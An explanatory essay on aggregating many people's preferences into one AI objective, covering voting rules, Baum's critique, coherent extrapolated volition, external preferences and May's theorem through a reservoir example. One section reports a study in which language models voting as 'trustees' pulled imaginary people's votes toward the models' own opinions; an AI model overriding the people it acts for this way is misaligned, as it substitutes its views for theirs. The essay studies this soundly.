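# Aggregating the preferences of many people into one objective for AI decision-making

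## What it means to build one objective from many people's preferences

Preference aggregation combines many people's preferences into a single choice or ranking. Elections do this with ballots, and markets do something like it with money. The same problem comes up in artificial intelligence whenever one system acts for many people who disagree about what it should do. A common proposal is to find out what each person prefers now, give everyone equal weight, combine the results by a vote or a sum, and have the AI pursue whatever ranks highest.

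Some of the plainest statements of the proposal come from its critics. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe four assumptions that they find throughout the field and want to move past. One is that an AI acting for several people should satisfy their aggregate preferences as far as it can. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) reports that most existing attempts to aggregate values in AI rely on a sum of utilities or a simple majority vote.

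In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes aggregating people's preferences from asking people to vote on an AI's principles. In an "aggregationist" design, the AI responds to people's preferences in real time. In a "democratic" design, people debate and vote on principles or goals, which the AI then follows.

### A reservoir and 100 residents

Suppose an AI manages the reservoir of a community of 100 residents and must choose one of three policies for the year. Under Spend it releases most of the stored water for use now. Under Keep it holds most of the water back. Moderate lies in between. The residents rank the policies like this:

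| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Spend | Moderate | Keep |
| 30 | Keep | Moderate | Spend |
| 25 | Moderate | Keep | Spend |

Each row shows a preference ordering, one person's ranking of the options from best to worst. Social choice theory, the study of collective decision procedures, normally requires such a ranking to be complete and transitive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. A ranking is complete if the person can compare any two options, with ties allowed. It is transitive if, for example, a resident who prefers Spend to Moderate and Moderate to Keep also prefers Spend to Keep.

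The full list of 100 orderings is a profile, and an aggregation rule is a function that turns any profile into one collective choice, ranking or score. "The option with the most first places wins" is an aggregation rule, and so is "do whatever resident number 17 wants". The definition allows many rules even in small cases. With three people voting between two options, there are 8 possible profiles, and if each can lead to a win for either option or a tie, there are 3 to the power of 8, or 6,561, different rules. For 100 residents with three options, the number of profiles alone is 6 to the power of 100, even if no resident ranks two options equally. Theorists therefore write down conditions that a good rule should meet and work out which rules meet them. Equal weight, which theorists call anonymity, is one such condition. It requires the result to stay the same if any two residents swap ballots,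 so it excludes the rule that follows only resident 17.

A ranking doesn't show how strongly a person prefers one option to another. To include that, theorists use a utility function, which assigns each option a number, higher for options the person prefers. If a resident ranks Spend first, Moderate second and Keep last, both 10, 9, 0 and 10, 1, 0 fit that ranking. On an ordinal reading, only the order matters, so the two sets carry the same information. On a cardinal reading, the gaps matter too. A resident with 10, 9, 0 finds Moderate nearly as good as Spend and Keep much worse, while one with 10, 1, 0 strongly prefers Spend to both other options.

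Cardinal numbers still have no natural zero or unit, much like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Doubling 10, 9 and 0 and adding 100 gives 120, 118 and 100, which describe the same person because the drop from Moderate to Keep is still nine times the drop from Spend to Moderate. Economists in the 1930s wanted to abandon cardinal utility as a leftover from the psychology of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it survived because of a method for building the numbers out of preferences, which Frank Ramsey devised in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern devised again in 1944.

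The free choice of unit becomes a problem when we add scores across people. Suppose one resident scores Spend 3 and Keep 0, and a neighbour scores Spend 0 and Keep 5. Keep has the higher total, 5 to 3. Doubling the first resident's scores doesn't change that resident's preferences, but it makes Spend win, 6 to 5. Adding scores therefore requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgment about whose gain is larger, which can't be derived from the two residents' separate preferences.

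### From voting theory to machine ethics

Social choice theory has medieval precursors, but its first landmark came in 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet pointed out that majority preferences can be circular even when every individual's preferences are consistent. If a third of a group ranks x, y, z, another third y, z, x, and the rest z, x, y, then two-thirds prefer x to y, two-thirds prefer y to z, and two-thirds prefer z to x. His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda defended a different method, which awards points by rank. The second landmark came in 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no possible method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of five conditions that each look mild.

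Machine ethics, the attempt to build moral standards into machines, later adopted the structure of social choice but little of its theory. From 2000 Colin Allen and co-authors wrote about "bottom-up" ethics, in which a machine picks up values from those around it, as a child does. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on superintelligent AI, proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the machine would work out what humankind would want if people knew more and thought faster, and act on that. Both schemes merge many people's values into one set. Yet Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, searched the writings on them and found only one brief discussion of social choice. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, groups these schemes with a later proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for machines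 whose only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.

By then companies faced this problem in practice. They were training chatbots on people's judgments of their outputs, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and those people did not always agree. After a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, twelve researchers, including Russell, wrote a position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024). They urge developers to use social choice theory to decide which people give feedback, in what form, and how to combine it.

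Baum wrote the same year that few AI systems based on social choice were in operation, and that those were mainly for research. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when evaluators really disagree, fitting one scoring function to all their judgments is already preference aggregation, whether or not anyone thought of it that way. By that standard, Baum's count looks too low.

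### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum's main claim is that society has many aggregate views, not a single one for an AI to discover. Which one results depends on three decisions by the designer.

Standing is the question of who counts. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants. Driving fast suits them, but driving slowly saves energy and suits almost everyone else. One study he cites found that energy efficiency per mile varies by 13% depending on how the car's makers program it, which adds up over a worldwide fleet. If the car learns only from its occupants, the people who live with its pollution have no standing. It is harder to decide whether to count children, since about a quarter of humanity is under 15 and elections routinely exclude them. Violent or cruel preferences might be a reason to exclude some people, but ideas about who is unfit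 to take part have changed a great deal over time. The question also applies to future people and animals, and to AI systems, which could outvote everyone else by copying themselves. In the reservoir case, specifying "100 residents" already leaves out farmers downstream, who might dispute that choice.

Measurement means finding out what each person prefers. Ballots, surveys, purchases and observed behaviour can give different answers for the same person. A resident of the reservoir community, for example, could easily tick Keep on a questionnaire and still run the sprinklers all August. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copies her driving will speed, while one that follows her answers about how she ought to drive will save energy, and either could be defended as reflecting her true view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against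 the present, in which the estimated discount rates run from −6% to infinity. A negative rate means people value a future gain more than a present one, and an infinite rate means they give it no value. Some of the spread reflects what the studies asked about, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to method.

Aggregation is the question of how to combine the answers. Here Conitzer and colleagues have a neat example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank A, B, C; four rank A, C, B; nine rank B, C, A; four rank C, A, B; and two rank C, B, A. Three well-known rules give these results:

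- The Borda count awards two points for a first place and one for a second. C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins.
- Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C with six. Four of those six ballots pass to A and two to B, and A wins by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs works from head-to-head majorities. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, which makes a circle. The rule drops the narrowest victory, A over B. That leaves B ahead of C and C ahead of A, so B wins.

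All three rules satisfy anonymity, so the instruction to weight people equally does not determine which rule to use, and any of the three options could win.

Designers can also decide by accident how much each person's preferences count. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, and a vocal minority of users taught it obscenities by talking to it a great deal. Baum describes the implicit rule as "vote early and often" and thinks giving each person an equal say might have worked better.

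Conitzer and colleagues point out that somebody must also decide what the options are, a decision missing from Baum's list. A town meeting can write down three policies, but a chatbot's options might be two sample replies, every possible reply to a question, or even every possible setting of the network's parameters. Nobody can rank every option in the last two cases.

### Why the AI cannot make these decisions itself

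Baum argues that a designer can't leave the machine to study society and work out who should count and how, because someone must make some of those choices before it can start. If the reservoir AI polls the 100 residents on whether farmers downstream should have standing, the poll already excludes the farmers. If it asks residents to vote on whether ballots or water meters are the better guide to what people want, it is already relying on ballots. If the residents pick the combining rule by majority vote, somebody has already chosen majority rule for that vote. Baum's historical example is women's suffrage. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Baum's 2024 paper calls this difficulty the "democratic imposition problem", a term from Prasad, who has written on social choice as a tool for aligning AI.

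The process can later change these starting choices, as electorates have done by extending the vote to more people, and Baum allows for that. But the original set-up determines who takes part in the change, so a bad set-up may be hard to correct from within the process. An AI could also work out for itself who ought to count, without polling anyone. Its answer would then rest on its own ethical judgment or on one its designers gave it, which people who favour aggregation mostly want to avoid.

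### Why ask everyone?

Baum examines three justifications for building an AI this way. The procedural justification is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Yudkowsky, for example, held that an AI's programmers deserve no bigger vote than anyone else. The abstention justification is that designers would rather leave ethical questions to society than settle them themselves. They may simply lack interest, or they may be modest about their own views because every moral theory so far faces serious objections. The wise-crowd justification is that a group produces better results than one person.

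A designer cannot abstain from shaping the objective, because the designer has to choose who counts, how to ask them and how to combine their answers.

The other two justifications conflict. The claim that crowds get better results requires a standard of "better". The crowd's own views can't be that standard, because the claim would then be only that the crowd does well by its own standard. The standard has to come from an ethical view fixed in advance, but the procedural justification is meant to stop designers from imposing such a view. Anyone who holds both views needs to say which takes priority when the crowd is wrong by the outside standard. That could happen often if, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has worried, large parts of humanity have base or evil preferences.

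The conflict is much milder for questions of fact, where the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Condorcet also proved that if each voter is right more often than a coin toss, and the voters err independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. Three voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 65% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the group grows. If each is right less than half the time, a bigger group does worse. Whether next summer will be dry is a question of fact, but whether to choose Spend or Keep is only partly one, since residents who agree on the forecast can still want different things.

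Baum accepts the remaining justification, the procedural one, only in a weakened form, which is that asking people at most reduces how far designers impose their own views. The reduction might be large, though. Designers impose much less by giving each of 100 adults one ballot than by choosing Keep themselves and informing the adults. Conitzer and colleagues also expect broader support for a system that takes many people's input, and this reason requires no outside standard of correct values. Baum would still rather focus on the embedded choices, most of all standing. A self-driving car that counts future generations may well save energy whether its designers aggregated people's views or programmed in a fixed utilitarian principle.

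## Which preferences to count: momentary, idealised, and those about other people

The table of reservoir residents gives each person one preference ordering. But Rosa, a resident who ticks Keep on a questionnaire and runs her sprinklers anyway, seems to have two. An hour with a hydrologist might give her a third. The designer has to choose which of these goes into the profile.

A momentary preference is what a person prefers when asked or when acting, given their beliefs, moods and habits at the time. A full description of one specifies a person, a moment and two options. For example, on 1 May, given what she knows that day, Rosa prefers Spend to Keep. A stated preference is what she reports, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers from her choices. Both are evidence about her momentary preference, but both can mislead, because Rosa may adjust her answer to look public-spirited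 or leave the sprinklers on only because she forgot about them. A lasting preference is one she still has next year. An idealised preference is one she would have if she were better informed and had reflected carefully, so she may never actually have it.

R. M. Hare also distinguished the time at which someone has a preference from the time the preference is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes his three kinds. In April, Rosa wants to fill her pool that month (a now-for-now preference) and to make do with short showers in August (now-for-then). When August comes, she wants a long shower (then-for-then). An AI that counts only her momentary preferences in April includes the first two but misses the third, which is the one that matters to her by August.

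Hare answered that a person should have an overriding preference now for satisfying now-for-now and then-for-then preferences as far as possible. Rosa's preferences in August could then override the plans she made in April for that month. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, remarks that this requirement can easily look ad hoc. Counting every preference has odd results too. If a preference gains weight with every year someone holds it, Rosa's twenty years of wanting a lawn outweigh her change of mind last month.

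### Taking people as they are

The great advantage of momentary preferences is that somebody can check them. If the AI records Rosa as a Spend voter, it can ask her, and she can correct it. Nobody can check in that way what she would prefer with full information. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, wanted ethics to use "informed preferences", the ones a person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. But he accepted that these are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. He also noticed that anyone working out another person's informed preferences must rely on their own best beliefs about the facts, including any mistaken ones. Two observers who disagree about the climate will credit Rosa with different informed preferences.

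Taking people at their word also guards against paternalism. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) leans towards idealised preferences but asks how we would know that our second-guessing of people is more accurate than their own introspection. He adds that even if it were, controlling people this way could cause resentment and enable authoritarian leaders. Harsanyi thought a democratic society could coerce adults for their own good only to prevent "utterly intolerable damage". He saw much less wrong with declining to help, since nobody is obliged to buy an alcoholic another drink. That distinction works well enough between friends, but it works badly for an AI that controls the only reservoir, because residents it declines to supply can't get water elsewhere.

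The first argument against counting momentary preferences is that they can rest on ignorance. Harsanyi imagines Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, which would do almost nothing for him, when medicine A is the best treatment. A doctor who gives him B does not seem to have served his preferences in any sense that matters.

A person's impulses can also conflict with what they have decided they want. Harsanyi gives the example of Jack, a heavy smoker who decides to quit after much soul-searching and seeks medical help, but still smokes nearly every time he has the urge. An AI that learned Jack's preferences from his purchases would keep supplying him with cigarettes. Asking which desire is stronger doesn't settle which one to count, because "stronger" could mean the desire he feels more intensely, the one that determines what he does, or the one he would choose to have satisfied.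 Harsanyi favours the last.

Better information would help Ron, and Jack has already reflected. But information may do nothing for people who have adapted to deprivation, a problem that the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Jon Elster both emphasised in the 1980s. People who go without something for long enough often stop wanting it. Suppose one household at the far end of the pipes has lived on a few buckets a day for twenty years and now says, sincerely, that a few buckets are plenty. An AI that counts this preference accurately will go on sending a few buckets. The household isn't wrong about any fact, so more information won't change its mind, though thinking about how it came to want so little might.

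### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition goes much further than supplying missing facts. The page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia about AI alignment, describes a superintelligent AI that would do what currently existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, thought as fast as it did, considered all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control. The AI would act only where most people, so extrapolated, would predictably want the same thing.

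People act on idealised preferences in everyday life. If a friend asks you for orange juice from the fridge and you find only lemonade, you bring the lemonade because your friend would want it if they knew what was in the fridge. Yudkowsky extends this idea from knowing more facts to hearing moral arguments and knowing oneself better. A man who wants revenge on a rival family might change his mind after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations.

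The word "coherent" limits the AI to acting on wishes that people would still share if they knew more. Nearly everyone would still want not to be killed by a runaway machine, but they might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should leave those alone. In the reservoir community, all 100 residents would presumably want the dam to hold and the water to be safe. They might never agree on Spend or Keep, and then the procedure would give the AI no instruction on the one question they asked. Arbital describes a fallback for two people who want different juices when you can carry only one. You bring a juice they both like if there is one. Otherwise you look for a juice that one of them likes and the other doesn't much mind, and flip a coin to decide whom to favour. For the reservoir, this suggests Moderate, which no resident ranks last.

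One reason to idealise preferences is that people's current ones may be mistaken. In a thought experiment on Arbital, the ancient Greeks build a superintelligence and tell it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Accurately counting their momentary preferences would have made the mistake permanent, whereas following what they would have wanted on reflection at least gives them a chance to correct it. Yudkowsky also hopes that people who disagree about what is right can agree on this procedure, much as two scientists with different estimates of an electron's mass can agree on how to measure it. He never meant it for anyone's first AI, though. Arbital describes it as a possible target for a second one, after a more limited system has dealt with the immediate danger.

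Baum doubts that idealisation reliably improves people's views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that bringing people into existence can harm them but can't benefit them, and concludes that humanity should stop having children and die out. Benatar has thought about this very carefully, but few people with ordinary moral views would want that outcome. Baum says that if thinking harder can lead someone to this conclusion, the views people hold before reflecting are sometimes better.

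This objection is weaker against Yudkowsky's version than against idealisation in general, because one philosopher's conclusion would have no effect unless most people's extrapolated selves came to share it. Baum grants that nobody knows whether cases like Benatar's are outliers or the norm. Calling the conclusion "worse" also requires an outside standard, as the wise-crowd justification did.

His other objection, that somebody has to choose the procedure, is harder to answer. Yudkowsky wanted people to have "grown up farther together" instead of reflecting "alone in a padded cell", because he expected company to make them nicer. Baum replies that groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and that individuals working largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy. The designer must also decide how long the reflection lasts and what to do with contradictions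 that survive it. Arbital concedes a similar point about self-control, which raises the question of which parts of a person should govern the others. Tomasik agrees that procedures may give very different answers and finds this troubling, but would still rather pick a plausible one than give up on idealising. That seems reasonable for a philosopher weighing what is good for people, but for an AI that acts on the answer, the choice of procedure can matter as much as the choice of voting rule.

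### Language models as delegates and trustees

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on what happens when a language model second-guesses people's preferences. It borrows a distinction from political theory between a delegate, who votes as constituents would, and a trustee, who uses independent judgement about what is good for them. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that he would act as a trustee.

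GPT-4o wrote 100 biographies of imaginary Americans. Four now outdated models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) then voted on each person's behalf on ten contested policies, such as raising the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as keeping fluoride in the water. As delegates, the models predicted each person's vote. As trustees, they estimated how well off the person would be after a "yes" and after a "no", and chose the vote that scored higher.

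In one version of the trustee task, the model gave each vote a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods. The researchers multiplied the score for period *t* by α to the power of *t*, with the first period as *t* = 0, and added up the results. With α at 1, the last five years count as much as the first, and lower values give later periods less weight. Suppose a model scores Spend at 80 for Rosa's first five years and 40 for each later period, and scores Keep at 40 for the first five years and 60 for each later period. With α at 1, Keep wins by 340 to 280. With α at 0.5, Spend wins by about 119 to 98. A second version used two scores, short-term and long-term, with an adjustable weight between them.

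Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own opinion on every policy, with no biography attached. They then measured how often the votes cast for the imaginary people matched that opinion. On contested policies, the match grew in all four models once the trustee put most weight on the long term:

| Model | Delegate votes matching the model's own opinion | Long-term trustee votes matching it |
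|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Averaged over the models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On the minimum wage, however, Claude Sonnet's votes moved slightly away from its own opinion. The votes of imaginary Republicans changed most. On contested policies, they agreed with the model's opinion 19% of the time under a delegate and nearly 62% under a trustee, while agreement for Democrats fell from 92% to 86%. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

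On the five policies where experts agree, trustee votes moved towards the expert view in three of the four models. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was the exception. Its agreement with the experts on tariffs fell from 64% to 3%, apparently because its answers depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

A model that only pulled every vote towards its own view would make trustees look wiser on settled questions and more biased on open ones, because the models' own opinions already matched the experts' on all five settled questions. The experiment can't distinguish this from good judgement. It also can't show whether the trustees served anyone's interests, because the biographies don't belong to real people who could be asked. It is only indirect evidence about Yudkowsky's proposal, since estimating someone's long-term welfare differs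 from working out what they would want after reflection. It does fit Harsanyi's observation that whoever works out your informed preferences does so with their own beliefs.

### Preferences about other people's lives

Rosa may also want her neighbour Karl to stop growing roses. Philosophers call this an external preference, one about other people's lives instead of one's own. Many external preferences are kind, some are meddlesome, and others are hostile. According to Edge's *Antisocial Preferences*, researchers have studied such spite with "money burning" games and found that some people will make others worse off even at a cost to themselves.

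Harsanyi argued in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) that preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice should get no weight. His reason was that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person is no reason to help that person hurt another. Someone with malicious preferences still belongs to the moral community, and all their other preferences still count. The later *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* went further and excluded all external preferences from social utility, including kind ones.

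The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a reason for that wider exclusion in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), using the example of a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. If 40 residents want to swim, 45 want to see plays, and 15 would use neither but vote for the pool because they admire athletes, the pool wins by 55 to 45. Dworkin called this double counting, because each swimmer benefits from their own preference and also from other people's wish that swimmers do well. The result is worse when the 15 vote against the theatre because they despise the people who go there.

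H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that each admirer has only one ballot, like everyone else, and that throwing it out would treat people unequally. Hart seems right about the arithmetic for votes, but Dworkin can still object to a rule that makes your share depend on what your neighbours think of you.

When utilities are summed, a benefit to one person is counted again for each person who cares about them. If Karl gains 5 units from extra water, and Rosa and three other friends each value his gain at 2, the total rises by 13. The same gain to a resident with no friends raises it by only 5. To avoid this double counting, Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, would leave out pure concern for others and count only the happiness that Rosa herself feels at Karl's good fortune. This rule would also count the pleasure that someone takes in Karl's dying roses.

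Sen showed in 1970 that external preferences cause problems even without malice or double counting. He proved that no rule can always find a best option, however people rank the options, while also meeting two conditions. The first is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the rule must rank the preferred option higher. The second is that at least two people must each have some private matter, a pair of options between which their own preference is final.

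His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then to read it himself, and likes it least if nobody does. If each person's own reading is his own business, Prude's preference ranks "nobody reads" above "Prude reads", and Lewd's ranks "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads". But both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads". These rankings form a cycle, so every option has another ranked above it.

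The general proof builds the same circle from any two people with such rights:

- Suppose their private pairs share an option, so that the first person decides between x and y and the second between w and x. Let the first rank x, y, w and the second y, w, x, and let everyone else prefer y to w. The first person's right puts x above y, unanimity puts y above w, and the second person's right puts w above x.
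- If the pairs share nothing, say x and y for the first person and z and w for the second, let the first rank w, x, y, z and the second y, z, w, x. Let everyone else prefer w to x and y to z. The circle then runs from w to x to y to z and back to w.
- If both people have the final say over the same pair, they need only disagree.

If residents have preferences about each other's gardens, an AI may be unable both to let each household run its own garden and to avoid picking a plan that every resident likes less than another.

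### A majority with a mild wish to do harm

The forum essay *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that counting external preferences, those about other people, can be dangerous. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and have a mild preference, all else equal, for an AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Suppose the AI always chooses the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. The majority's favourite option would then always win, so the AI would hurt the 49% as much as it could without giving up anything the majority wants more.

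If two plans for the reservoir treat the 51 residents identically but one treats the 49 more cruelly, the 51 slightly prefer the crueller plan, so it wins by 51 to 49. The same comparison eliminates every plan except the cruellest one available. The 49 desperately want to avoid this and the 51 barely care, but a head-to-head vote counts only which option each person prefers. The result also holds in a version of the rule where people vote on lotteries over outcomes.

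Ordinary majorities seldom oppress a minority as large as 49% of a country, because doing so is expensive and may start a civil war. People who only mildly like the idea won't accept that expense and risk. Elections also fill offices with limited powers, which courts and other institutions check. A sufficiently powerful AI would remove the expense and the risk, so the majority would no longer have that reason for restraint.

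The argument follows directly from the definition of a Condorcet winner, but it assumes a majority that agrees about everything. That assumption is extreme, and the residents in the original table have no such bloc. Better information wouldn't necessarily help, because the essay supposes the AI already works from extrapolated wishes. However, Arbital's account of coherent extrapolated volition, unlike a majority vote, lets a few people with a strong preference outweigh many with a weak one, so a small group that cares deeply about animals could be enough to stop the AI from harming them.

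One repair is to have the delegates who represent each person bargain as if a random draw would settle the vote. The 51 would then face a 49% chance of losing everything, so they drop their mild wish. Yudkowsky's later version of coherent extrapolated volition used a bargaining procedure of this kind, adapted from Bostrom. But the procedure gives power to anyone who sincerely wants to do terrible harm. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with this objection and accepts it.

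In his example, 1% of people want to create a hell for everybody else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For everyone else, the random draw is worth 1% of −100 plus 99% of +1, or −0.01, while getting nothing is worth 0. The other 99% would therefore do better to give the whole future to the 1%, on condition that there is no hell. A comment on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* points out that the same problem can arise with much lower stakes, such as when five people share out cake and spankings and one of them is a sadist.

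Allowing only plans that make nobody worse off would remove the threat. But in a population of billions, every plan, including doing nothing, makes somebody worse off, so the delegates would have nothing to bargain over.

### Filtering preferences before counting them

In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong suggests two ways to filter people's preferences before combining them. One drops every preference about other people, much as Harsanyi did in his later work. The other drops only the "anti-altruistic" ones, which is close to Harsanyi's position in 1977.

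Dropping every preference about other people solves the problems of the malicious 51% and of Dworkin's admirers of athletes. It also resolves Sen's paradox. Prude now cares only about not reading the book himself, and Lewd only about reading it, so Lewd reads it and their rights don't conflict. But by their full preferences, both would rather Prude read it than Lewd. As Armstrong says, the filter also removes the wish that other people should have basic rights or live free from oppression. It removes most views about what kind of society to live in, too. If a resident favours Keep for the sake of farmers downstream, or of grandchildren not yet born, that reason no longer counts.

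People can also get around the filter by redescribing what they want. Hajdin mentions a possible argument that most hostility to homosexuality is really a preference for the experience of living in a certain kind of social order. Described that way, the preference concerns the person's own life, so the filter doesn't exclude it.

Armstrong's narrower filter keeps kind preferences about other people and tries to remove only the cruel ones. He would still count a wish for punishment as a deterrent, or as retribution owed to a victim, but not for the sake of abstract justice. He thinks this compromise might win majority support, since people tend to care more about their own lives than about controlling other people's. He also recognises that the filter is hard to define, because wanting higher status for yourself and wanting lower status for everyone else may be the same wish. Sen's example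 is also hard to classify, because Prude might want to spoil Lewd's fun or might sincerely believe that the book would corrupt him. Whoever writes the filter therefore has to judge motives. Because the filter keeps friendly preferences, the resident with four friends still counts for more than the one with none.

Neither filter stops a majority that is merely greedy. Suppose the 51 residents bear the other 49 no ill will but want the whole reservoir for their own gardens. Both filters keep that preference because it is about their own lives and isn't hostile, so the plan that sends all the water to them still wins every vote by 51 to 49.

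## Giving each person one equal vote

A majority of 51 can take the whole reservoir because each resident has one equal vote and nothing else counts. Even so, the case for letting a majority decide is strong when there are only two options. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions, each of which looks fair. Suppose the residents must choose between Spend and Keep, and each may vote for either or abstain. The conditions are:

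- Decisiveness: every possible set of ballots leads to exactly one result, which is a win for Spend, a win for Keep or a tie.
- Anonymity: swapping two residents' ballots changes nothing.
- Neutrality: if every vote for Spend becomes a vote for Keep and the reverse, the result flips too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied and a resident shifts towards it, it wins outright.

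Following *Kenneth O. May* (Hansen, 2009), we can write 1 for a vote for Spend, −1 for a vote for Keep and 0 for an abstention. The result under majority rule then depends only on whether the sum of these numbers is positive, negative or zero.

Only majority rule satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Suppose 50 residents vote for Keep and 50 for Spend. If everyone switches sides, the count is still 50 to 50, so by anonymity the result must stay the same, but by neutrality it must also reverse, which is possible only if the result is a tie. If one Spend voter then moves to Keep, Keep wins 51 to 49 by positive responsiveness, and it still wins as more residents move to it. In the reservoir community, Keep beats Spend 55 to 45 because the 25 residents who like Moderate best prefer Keep to Spend.

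Dropping one of the conditions in May's theorem allows rules other than majority rule. Counting resident 17's ballot twice breaks only anonymity, and declaring a tie unless one side has two-thirds of the votes breaks only positive responsiveness. Choosing Keep unless two-thirds vote for Spend breaks only neutrality. That might be sensible for a reservoir, since stored water can be released later but released water can't be recovered. The theorem is a good argument for majority rule only where nobody has a reason to favour one option in advance.

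### Three options, three winners

With three options, "what the majority wants" no longer has one meaning. Under plurality, each resident names one option and the one with the most votes wins. A Condorcet winner, as before, wins every head-to-head vote, and the Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. The original 100 ballots give these results:

| Rule | Spend | Moderate | Keep | Winner |
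|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 45 | 25 | 30 | Spend |
| Head-to-head victories | 0 | 2 | 1 | Moderate |
| Borda score | 90 | 125 | 85 | Moderate |
| Instant runoff (final round) | 45 | out | 55 | Keep |

Head to head, Moderate beats Spend by 55 to 45 and Keep by 70 to 30. Instant runoff still eliminates Moderate because it has the fewest first-choice votes.

Plurality does worst here because it picks Spend, which loses to each of the other options head-to-head. This makes Spend the Condorcet loser, and Borda knew in the 18th century that plurality can elect such an option. The problem is mostly that the ballot collects too little information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, Robert Goodin and Christian List proved in 2006 that if people may only name one option or abstain, May's conditions lead to plurality for any number of options.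 An AI that asks residents only for their favourite does not collect the information that would have pointed to Moderate.

An option's Borda score is the total number of votes it receives across its head-to-head contests. Moderate's 125 points, for example, are its 55 votes against Spend plus its 70 against Keep. Condorcet instead counts how many of those contests an option wins. The two methods agree on the winner here but not on second place, because Keep beats Spend head-to-head but has fewer points.

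Pairwise majority voting and the Borda count can also disagree about the winner. In an example of Condorcet's with 81 voters, A beats B by 41 to 40 and beats C easily, but B leads A on Borda points by 109 to 101. The mathematician Donald Saari argues that B should win. Thirty of the voters split evenly among the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, which form a cycle, and three more form the reverse cycle. Saari thinks these ballots cancel out, leaving 48 voters who prefer B to A by 28 to 20. Defenders of Condorcet reply that a majority would vote to replace B with A if B took office. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the dispute unsettled.

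Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more options, any voting rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one will sometimes give people a better result if they don't vote. This is awkward for an AI that relies on residents answering its questions.

### When the majority goes round in a circle

Suppose that a year later the residents' preferences are as follows:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
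|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Spend | Moderate | Keep |
| 33 | Moderate | Keep | Spend |
| 32 | Keep | Spend | Moderate |

Spend beats Moderate by 67 to 33, Moderate beats Keep by 68 to 32, and Keep beats Spend by 65 to 35, so there is no Condorcet winner. Plurality and Borda both pick Spend, even though 65 residents prefer Keep to Spend. On Borda points, Spend leads Moderate by only 102 to 101.

If the AI puts the options to the vote two at a time, the order determines the winner. If Spend faces Moderate first, Spend wins and then loses to Keep. Starting with Moderate against Keep leads to Spend winning, and starting with Keep against Spend leads to Moderate winning. With four options, whoever sets the order can sometimes even elect an option that every voter ranks below another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three voters who rank the candidates B-D-C-A, A-B-D-C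 and C-A-B-D. A chair who asks about A and B, then A and C, then C and D gets D elected, although all three voters prefer B to D.

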